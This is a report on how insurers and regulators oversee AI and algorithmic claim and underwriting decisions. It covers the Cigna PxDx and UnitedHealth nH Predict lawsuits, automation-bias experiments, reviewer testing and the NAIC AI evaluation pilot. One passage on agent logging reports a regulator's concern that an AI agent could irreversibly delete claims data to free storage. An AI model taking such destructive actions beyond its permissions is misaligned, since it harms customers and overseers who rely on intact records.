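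Under European law, when a company makes a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the customer consented, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. They can also have inaccurate personal data corrected. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the company must also explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. Without that explanation, the customer wouldn't know which mistake to look for.

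Customers' rights vary more in the United States. People with private health insurance can appeal a denied claim to the insurer and then, in many medical disputes, to an independent reviewer. If a home or motor insurer raises a premium because of a credit report, federal law requires it to tell the customer, who can dispute errors in the report. Customers have less protection when the information comes from a newer source. Kochenburger told the NAIC that consumers lack rights over how insurers use AI in underwriting and claims.

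A right to contest a decision can fail in practice. For example, the NAIC described to the IAIS roof scores based on aerial photographs that owners can't reproduce. Suppose an insurer refuses to renew a policy because the photograph shows missing tiles, but the owner replaced the roof a month after the photograph was taken. If an employee reviews the decision by running the same photograph through the same model, the owner will get the same refusal.

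A useful procedure would give the owner the image, its date and the defect the model found. It would accept other evidence, such as an inspector's report or the roofer's invoice, and send the case to someone with authority to overrule the score. The insurer should pause the non-renewal during the review, since the owner may otherwise lose cover while waiting for an answer. State legislators are working on insurers' use of aerial images separately from the general AI act, and NCOIL's July 2026 agenda listed continued discussion of a model act on the subject.

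When an insurer overrules a decision based on old data, it also has to correct its own file and tell the vendor that supplied the score. Otherwise the same photograph could raise the owner's premium at the next renewal, or lead another insurer that buys the vendor's scores to refuse to cover the house.

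## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Sending every denial to a doctor protects patients only if the doctor notices the wrong ones. Two lawsuits against large American health insurers concern how company doctors and care staff used software's output. Neither case had gone to trial by September 2026, and both companies deny wrongdoing. Experiments give firmer evidence on how well people check a machine's advice. Most were done in medicine and banking, because researchers have published little on claims adjusters and underwriters.

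### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checked claims against Cigna's list of the illnesses for which it accepted certain tests and treatments. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

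Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, but would have taken 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose \$350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim, calling the test unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

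Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company said that the review takes place only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Software that compares each claim with a fixed list is much simpler than machine learning, but it is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and in both cases the question is whether the doctors who sign off on the output catch its errors.

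Customers sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors operated the system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the promise doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

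The judge assumed that the customers' account was true, since a ruling at this stage settles only whether the legal claim is plausible (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna's evidence was a sworn statement from one of its medical officers, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it. Customers usually can't see which system processed their claim, so they may find it hard to prove that PxDx did, even when they are right.

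Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they should also represent other customers. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

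The other case concerns care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, has a model called nH Predict that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

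Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used the model in place of doctors and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" or risk dismissal. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company promptly denied coverage again. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the model's forecast.

UnitedHealth denies these allegations. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions. In a 2024 brief, the company denied using nH Predict at all, but its later arguments concern what the tool is for. By 2026, it was calling the claim that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise."

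In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients pursue the other two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promises in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, so the case, like Cigna's, depends on whether a person really decided.

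In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the patients access to much of the evidence that would answer this. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. The court's latest ruling, a procedural *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal reply and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts. In that reply, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class.

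*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers the same period and found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures fit the patients' account, but they don't show that the model caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong. Many insurers relaxed their approval rules in 2020 because of the pandemic, so that year is a low starting point.

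### Why overturned appeals don't give the error rate

Potter explains that the 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict in social media posts is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The figure comes from the lawsuit. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure about the other denials.

The appeal figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers have the same gap. These insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. As noted earlier, about 12% of denials were appealed and just over 80% of those appeals succeeded, which comes to about 307,000 successful appeals. KFF's data for 2024 show about 4.1 million denials and nearly the same rates, with 11.5% of denials appealed and about 81% of those appeals successful.

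Successful appeals in 2023 amounted to just under 10% of all denials. The overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong. Even 10% may be too high an estimate of careless review, because some patients win by sending a document that the first reviewer never had.

In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine a random sample of 250 denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of June 2019. They concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but if the same rate applied in 2023, about 416,000 of that year's 3.2 million denials would have been wrong. Clinicians were already supposed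 to be reviewing such denials in 2019, so the study suggests that a review step can leave many errors in place.

### Experiments on human oversight

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. In their study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, some professionals used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated by gender. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

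This result is unsurprising because a single recommendation to prefer one applicant over another can look reasonable. Like small pricing errors, the bias shows up only across many decisions.

Doctors often miss obviously wrong answers in single cases too, although these should be easier to catch. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

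| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but the most experienced group still erred in more than half of those cases. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost the same. An insurer that tests its reviewers only on files where the tool is right would therefore not learn which of them can catch the tool's errors.

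Bad AI advice can also make people less accurate than they would be without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A normal model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was old. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly help them.

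Training people in AI does not by itself ensure that they catch its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other received wrong advice in three of the cases and scored about 73%. The trial was small and had no group working without the chatbot, so it can't show how the misled doctors would have done unaided.

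### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is most of what an insurer's reviewers do.

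Even careful reviewers can lower accuracy. Take the earlier example of a tool that denies 200 claims a day, of which 8 denials are wrong and 192 are right. Suppose reviewers catch 5 of the 8 but also reverse 3% of the correct denials, or about 6. The number of errors rises from 8 to 9. This happens more easily with a better tool, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions they could wrongly reverse.

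Still, counting errors gives them all equal weight. If a wrong denial does \$2,000 of harm and an unjustified payment costs \$500, the 8 original errors, all wrong denials, cost \$16,000 a day. After review, the 3 remaining wrong denials and 6 unjustified payments cost \$9,000. Excluding the cost of staff time, review cuts the harm by nearly half, even though it makes the insurer's decisions slightly less accurate. An insurer should therefore decide which errors matter most before asking whether its reviewers improve on the tool.

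### When review helps

Two radiologists normally read each X-ray in Germany's breast cancer screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 463,094 women, comparing those whose radiologists used AI with the rest. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 among the rest, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use AI, which could explain part of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for it.

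The software had a feature that suits insurance well. If a radiologist marked an X-ray as normal but the AI considered it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The AI was checking a judgment the radiologist had already made, which is the reverse of most claims departments, where a person checks the AI's output.

A health insurer could copy this by having a doctor decide from the medical file first and showing the tool's recommendation only where the two disagree. This takes longer per file than approving a recommendation, so it makes most sense for operations and other treatment that patients can't safely go without.

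### What reviewers need

Time is the easiest condition to check. A doctor who spends 15 minutes on each file can read 28 in a seven-hour day. If the records show 500 signatures in a day, the doctor can't have spent that long on each file. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. Such a scorecard rewards speed, and an insurer that keeps one should at least add a measure of accuracy. A long review time doesn't prove that the review was careful, though, because a file can stay open while the doctor is away.

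Reviewers also need the authority to reverse a recommendation without asking a manager. In interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A short written rule can provide some of that guidance. For example, it could require reviewers to reverse any denial whose stated reason does not appear in the medical record.

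Reviewers must also be able to disagree without a penalty. Suppose a care coordinator handles 100 patients whose forecast stays average 20 days, or 2,000 days in total. A target of staying within 1% of the forecast allows 20 extra days. If two patients each need 10 days more than the model expected, they use up the allowance, and another patient can stay longer only if someone else leaves early. UnitedHealth disputes the patients' account, but any such target would discourage disagreement, even if every coordinator formally had full authority.

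A reviewer's independence matters most on appeal. In van Terheyden's case, Cigna's second reviewer agreed with the first, and only an outside reviewer reached a different conclusion from the same file. A second reviewer who works for the same manager and can see the first decision is likely to repeat it, and insurers can hide that decision at no cost.

Training works best when it covers the specific tool the reviewer checks. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI in general and were still misled. Reviewers of medical denials would probably gain more from studying 30 of their own tool's past mistakes, such as summaries that left out a specialist's letter. They also need to hear whether their decisions held up, for example on appeal, so they can learn from the results.

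The order in which reviewers see the file and the AI's answer also matters. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they worked no more slowly. Seeing the file first therefore protects reviewers from being led, but also means they ignore some good advice. That trade-off is usually worth making for denials of treatment, because wrongly rejecting a recommended denial costs the insurer money, while wrongly accepting one can deprive the patient of care.

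### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An insurer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. For medical claims, the insurer can take closed cases in which independent clinicians agreed that the treatment was justified, attach a recommendation to deny to each, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. No patient is waiting for the result, because the cases are already closed.

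Suppose reviewers catch 31 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 62%. With only 50 cases, chance could have changed this rate a good deal, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%. If they caught 124 of 200, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 55% and 68%.

Even with the wide interval, the insurer can decide whether to review complex and simple denials without planting 200 errors. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a catch rate of 60%, a review was worthwhile if the chance of error exceeded 3.3%. That threshold rises to 4.2% at a catch rate of 48% and falls to 2.7% at 74%. At both ends of the interval, complex denials, with a 10% chance of error, are worth reviewing, and simple ones, with a 2% chance, are not.

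The average catch rate can hide differences between types of error, so the results need to be broken down. The reviewers might have caught 24 of 25 obvious errors, such as a file that belonged to a different patient, but only 7 of 25 subtle ones, such as a misread scan. They would then need more time or specialist knowledge for difficult files, and a general reminder to be careful would achieve little. Individual scores are less reliable because each doctor sees few cases. If ten doctors share the 50 cases, each sees 5, and a doctor who catches all 5 could still have a true catch rate as low as 57%.

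Planting too many errors at once makes reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. The example insurer has 8 real errors among 200 denials a day, or 4%. Planting one error a day raises the share to about 4.5%, which is close enough to normal, and at that rate the test of 50 planted errors takes ten weeks.

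The insurer should also plant correct denials, because a reviewer who reverses everything would catch all 50 errors. If reviewers wrongly reverse 3 of 100 correct denials, the wrongful reversal rate is 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 8.5%. The insurer should tell staff that it runs tests and will use the results to improve the process, but not which files are tests. If managers punish low scores, reviewers will start trying to spot the test files.

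The same method can show whether a change in working conditions helps. An insurer might randomly assign half its reviewers to see the file before the recommendation, then compare the two groups. It would need about 100 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 62% to 80%.

The override rate can't replace these tests. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 denials, of which 40 are wrong:

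| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed | 30 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Correct denials reversed | 10 of 960 | 35 of 960 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 12.5% |
| Wrong denials left | 10 | 35 |

Team B leaves 35 patients wrongly denied even though both teams change exactly as many decisions as there are errors, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch the errors. Setting a target for the rate would be even worse, because a team could always meet it by reversing a few files at random. The rate can still show that reviewers have stopped checking decisions, as when it falls to zero on a tool that audits show is wrong 4% of the time.

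### Comparing AI's errors with people's

The Insurance Council of Australia told the IAIS that an AI system's errors should be compared with those of people doing the same task. This is a fair request. If a tool wrongly denies 4% of claims and the staff it would replace wrongly deny 7%, a supervisor that demands perfection only from software could leave customers with the higher error rate.

Insurance staff disagree with each other more than their managers think. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurer that gave the same cases to several underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as when one underwriter asks \$9,500 and another \$16,700 for the same risk. Among claims adjusters it was 43%. When two figures differ this much, at least one must be far from the right price, and the customer's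 premium depended on which underwriter handled the file.

In medicine, the comparison sometimes favours AI working alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could consult a chatbot scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while the chatbot by itself scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Models have improved greatly since. But the researchers had prepared tidy write-ups of these cases, and a real claim file may lack an important page. A doctor can phone the clinic to ask for it, which nobody in the experiment could do.

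For a fair comparison, an insurer can randomly assign similar past files to staff alone, the tool alone, or staff who review the tool's decisions. Clinicians then judge every decision without knowing which group it came from. Without the third group, the insurer might learn that the tool makes better decisions than its staff but not whether adding a reviewer improves the tool's decisions.

Equal error rates can also come with different kinds of harm. If 100 adjusters each make mistakes on 4% of claims for different reasons, the errors are scattered, and a refused customer who asks again may well get a different answer. If a tool is wrong on 4% of claims because it misreads every claim for dialysis, the errors all fall on dialysis patients, and asking again doesn't help. But the tool's error is much easier to fix once someone finds it.

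The measured effect of the software depends on what it is compared with. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, Cigna was then paying for all of these tests without review. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about \$2.4 million, or roughly \$135 per denial. Comparing the software with a doctor who reads the file would have missed the main effect, because without the software these claims would have been paid with no doctor reading them.

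## Showing a supervisor that the safeguards work

A supervisor usually reviews an insurer's decisions after they are made, so it depends on the records the insurer kept at the time. Many insurers may have few. In August 2026, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked AM Best's Edin Imsirovic whether insurers were putting their AI procedures in writing. According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic replied that he learns mostly from conversations, and that the most consistent answer he hears is that a human is in the loop. Even experienced reviewers often accept wrong recommendations, so that answer is weak evidence of a working safeguard without a record of what the human did.

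### Which records to keep

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Decision log | Claim number, time, version of the tool, data it received, its recommendation and the final decision |
| Version history | What changed and when, test results before launch, and who approved the change |
| Review record | Reviewer's name, documents opened, decision (including any override) and reasons in the reviewer's own words |
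| Alert log | Measure, alert limit, time of the alert, who responded and what they did |
| Reports to the board | High-risk systems, serious faults, number of customers harmed and overdue repairs |

The decision log must hold the data as the tool received it, because a patient's file may have grown since the decision and a rerun could give a different answer. The records also need shared claim and version numbers so that an examiner can link them. American states generally examine an insurer's finances at least once every five years, so an insurer that deletes its logs after two years may no longer have the ones an examiner needs.

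Insurers need a log of every action an AI agent takes, since it may look up a policy, change an address and send a payment within seconds. Imsirovic cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of 177,000 agent tools, in which the number of servers that could execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, raised the possibility that an agent could irreversibly delete claims data to free up storage. Insurers should therefore keep their logs where no AI system has permission to change them.

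Imsirovic said that a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of monitoring, and the earlier arithmetic supports him. A CUSUM with a limit of 4.7 gives about two false alarms a year even when the claims tool works normally. Over three years the insurer should expect about six, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 400 (e^−6). If the alert log is empty after three years, either the tool makes fewer errors than the insurer assumed or the monitoring did not work.

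He also said an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a reasonable minimum, but the insurer can pick its best case, so an examiner learns more by choosing which cases to review.

### Tracing one denied claim

Suppose an examiner visits the health insurer from the earlier examples in September 2026. She picks a \$900 physiotherapy claim that the insurer denied on 12 May because the patient supposedly had no doctor's referral. The patient did not appeal.

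1. **Decision log.** Version 3.2 of the tool recommended the denial. The log includes the full medical file that the tool received, with a referral letter on page 14.
2. **Version history.** The insurer installed version 3.2 on 4 May, after running it on 300 past cases. A manager approved it because only two answers had changed. None of the 300 files contained a scanned referral letter, which is what the new version misreads.
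3. **Review record.** A doctor signed the denial after 40 seconds. He opened the tool's summary but not the medical file, and his stated reason repeats the summary word for word.
4. **Alert log.** The CUSUM passed its limit on 13 May. A second clinician confirmed the problem, and the claims manager stopped the tool from denying physiotherapy claims that afternoon.
5. **List of reopened claims.** Clinicians reread the 1,600 denials issued since 4 May and reversed 128 of them, including this one. The insurer paid the patient on 27 May.
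6. **Report to the board.** The June report describes the faulty update and the 128 payments. It adds that a doctor had reviewed every denial.

The monitoring worked well in this case. The insurer found the fault in eight working days and paid a patient who had never complained. But the human review failed, and the board received a report that counted a signature as a review.

The examiner can't tell from one claim whether other reviews were equally careless. She could take 60 denials at random from the previous year and count the reviews in which nobody opened the medical file. If she finds 12, the rate in her sample is 20%, and the true rate is probably between 12% and 32%. If she finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

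She should also start some traces from the insurer's payment system. If it shows 4,000 denials in April but the decision log has only 3,880, the missing 120 may come from a tool that is not in the inventory. She would not find them by choosing cases from the log.

### What the NAIC's questionnaire asks

American regulators have drafted a questionnaire for such examinations. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but by August 2026 they had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). States don't have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*, and it adds to the handbooks that examiners already follow. The table describes its four parts, called exhibits, as they stood in version 5.0, the draft that regulators discussed on 31 August.

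| Exhibit | Main content | Questions on monitoring and human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A: extent of use | Number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory | Which models automate or augment decisions about customers |
| B: governance | The insurer's AI policies, as a written account or a checklist | How often it tests, whether the testers are independent of the developers, whether a human is in the loop, and how it finds and corrects errors |
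| C: high-risk models | Fifteen items on each model, including its version, limits and developer | How the insurer monitors performance, when it last tested the model, and whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions |
| D: model data | Twenty-five kinds of data, from aerial images to medical records, and who supplied them | None directly |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. An insurer may offer its existing inventory instead of filling in the counts.

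One question in Exhibit B asks whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced a system. If an insurer halved its team of reviewing doctors while the number of denials stayed the same, either each remaining doctor has half as much time per file or the insurer has stopped reviewing some of the files.

Version 5.0 also improved Exhibit C by adding questions about how the insurer validated the model before launch and how it monitors performance afterwards. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, an earlier draft, already had questions about tests of the model's outputs and the date of the last test.

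But no exhibit includes a question about the override rate, the number of alerts or the share of errors that reviewers catch. An insurer can truthfully answer that a human is in the loop and that it monitors for drift, even if the doctor spends 40 seconds on each file and nobody reads the alerts. An examiner would have to ask for those figures separately.

Regulators do ask for the vendor's name in Exhibit C, which could help with a problem that no single insurer can see. Imsirovic warned that many insurers may depend on the same vendors, so one weakness could affect all of them at once. If eight of twelve insurers name the same vendor for their claims models, regulators know which vendor's faulty update would do the most damage.

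### The pilot in twelve states

Ten states had joined the trial of the questionnaire when regulators drafted the plan for it, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026): Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. The states planned to focus on insurers based in their own state and to spend more time on high-risk systems than on back-office ones.

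Some states added the questionnaire to an examination they had already planned, while others sent it separately, and each state could change the questions. By July, some had not yet sent it because they were waiting for scheduled examinations, according to the NAIC. Participation could be compulsory for an insurer, depending on the state, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

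Regulators praised the process. Nicole Crockett of Florida said it had been effective because the states stayed engaged and worked closely together. The NAIC's August minutes describe how the states used the questionnaire but include no findings about the insurers that answered it.

The timetable allowed 30 days of public comment on version 5.0 in September and 14 days on version 6.0 in October. Regulators planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at their national meeting in November. It is not clear whether they adopted it.

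### What insurers objected to

Trade groups wanted more work on the questionnaire before any pilot. In *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a December 2025 letter, eight associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC, and RAA) asked regulators to publish a third version for comment. The ACLI argued separately, in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, that a more thoroughly vetted questionnaire would make the pilot more effective. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators remained committed to a 2026 pilot despite heavy industry criticism.

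The trade groups were right that the draft was unfinished. In July 2026, the ACLI reported that the term "material financial impact" had caused companies significant confusion. But a pilot is a good way to find such problems, and version 5.0 addressed many of the industry's requests.

| Request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Protect confidential answers | Says the state will keep them confidential under its own law |
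| Avoid duplicate requests from several states | Lets regulators accept an earlier answer if it is still current and applicable |
| Make clear that the questions create no new duties | Says so in Exhibit B |
| Leave out legal and compliance systems, and AI that sales agents choose themselves | Has no separate row for either |
| Define "AI model" and "material financial impact" | Defines both |
| Mark which questions belong to financial examinations and which to examinations of how insurers treat customers | Leaves examiners to select the relevant questions |
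| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Keeps it, with one column fewer |

Confidentiality mattered because the answers could reveal how an insurer prices risk or detects fraud. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said that examination law generally protects such information, but that many states protect it less when they review an insurer's rates. In December 2025, regulators removed the references to reviews of products and forms, according to the NAIC's minutes. This concession was sensible because it protected the answers and kept all the questions.

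To reduce duplicate requests, the ACLI wanted regulators to accept any answer an insurer had given in the past 12 months unless they had a specific reason not to. Dan Bumpus of Virginia objected that insurers' operations change quickly. If an insurer refits a pricing model every month, a year-old answer would describe a model twelve versions out of date, so regulators were right to keep deciding for themselves whether to accept earlier answers. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, the pilot states also held regular calls to avoid repeating each other's requests.

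The ACLI still considers Exhibit D too burdensome for its regulatory value. The ACLI's fallback proposal, to ask only about high-risk systems, seems reasonable for a first request. An examiner has little reason to know every data source behind a document search tool, but she can't look for hidden proxies for ethnicity in a pricing model without knowing what data the model uses.

The ACLI continued to ask that GLMs be left out, citing an EIOPA analysis. According to the ACLI, the analysis traced the risks of such models mainly to governance and business practices. But if so, regulators have all the more reason to ask how an insurer governs its GLMs.

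### Whether paperwork reveals harm

Consumer advocates have criticised regulators for asking too little. Hilton (2025) reported in *Switching Sides* that they called the NAIC's AI effort "devoid of any guidance", and that critics thought it reflected too close a relationship with the industry.

Governance documents don't show what happened to customers. Suppose two health insurers have the same written policy and both send every denial to a doctor, but 2% of denials are wrong at one and 8% at the other. Their answers to Exhibit B could be identical. To tell them apart, a regulator needs outcome data, such as denials by type of treatment, successful appeals and the results of blind audits.

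Regulators answer that the questionnaire is only one part of an examination. Under their handbooks, examiners can still request claim files and complaints. An earlier draft covered complaints in Exhibit A, but regulators moved the topic to Exhibit B. There, an insurer describes how it tracks complaints but need not report how many it received. When Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at the NAIC, asked about the move, NAIC staff member Miguel Romero said that regulators still wanted complaint information but that this might not be the best place to collect it.

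This is a fair answer for an insurer under examination, but it doesn't help regulators decide which insurers to examine. Ellsworth also asked whether regulators would look at governance before an examination or only during one. Daniel Mathis of Iowa expected the questions to fit into states' normal ongoing monitoring. Snyder wanted to limit them to examinations because the information is sensitive, and Ommen agreed that examinations were the best place for them. An insurer that is wrongly denying 8% of its claims might therefore not have to answer the questions for years.

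Requiring every insurer to report outcome data regularly, as Maryland's health insurers do each quarter, would help regulators find such companies sooner. Regulators would need separate figures for each kind of claim, because an insurer with more complex claims will deny more overall even if it is no harsher than its competitors.

Even good outcome data can't show why an insurer makes too many errors. In the traced claim, the denial rate might have led the examiner to the company, but the examiner found the misread letter and the 40-second review only through the version history and the review record. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, and the advocates are right that the questionnaire collects too little data on outcomes.

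Regulators could modestly improve Exhibit C by adding a few figures for each high-risk model: the number of adverse decisions, the override rate, the error rate in blind audits and the catch rate in tests with planted errors. States can already add such questions themselves. They should also recheck some of the audited files, because an insurer that reports its own error rate has a reason to audit leniently.

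### EIOPA's review and independent audits

National supervisors examine insurers in the European Union, and EIOPA tries to make their practices consistent. Its 2025 Opinion on AI says EIOPA will review those practices two years after publication, which would be in August 2027. The review could show, for example, that one supervisor accepts a doctor's signature as proof of oversight while another asks how long the doctor had the file open. Such comparisons are harder in the American pilot because each state could change the questions.

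Independent audits would check the insurers themselves. The IAIS declined to propose them for insurers' AI, but interest in them has grown in the wider AI industry. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and companies.

An insurer's outside auditor could do the same work as the examiner in the traced claim, but more often and with clinicians to reread the files. However, an auditor who depends on the insurer for next year's contract may avoid harsh findings. A supervisor could reduce this problem by approving the choice of auditor and receiving the full report directly.

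### When poor records lead to enforcement

Exhibit C includes a question about any regulatory action against the insurer over a high-risk model, from informal agreements to fines. But the questionnaire creates no new duties, so an examiner who finds no alert log would usually have to connect the gap to a breach of existing law, such as a state's ban on unfair claims practices. Colorado's AI regulation directly requires the life, motor and health insurers it covers to monitor, so a missing log would be more serious for them.

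A review in name only is also easier to punish where the law specifies what the reviewer must do. California requires a clinician to consider the patient's history before denying care as medically unnecessary, and a doctor who never opens the medical file has almost certainly not done so. But a home insurer's adjuster who spends 40 seconds on a storm claim may not have broken any specific rule on human review.

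The disputes over Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict are private lawsuits, not enforcement actions by a supervisor. Insurance Australia Limited, however, was fined in a case brought by a supervisor. That case did not depend on AI, but it shows that an insurer can face a large penalty when its checks miss an error for years.

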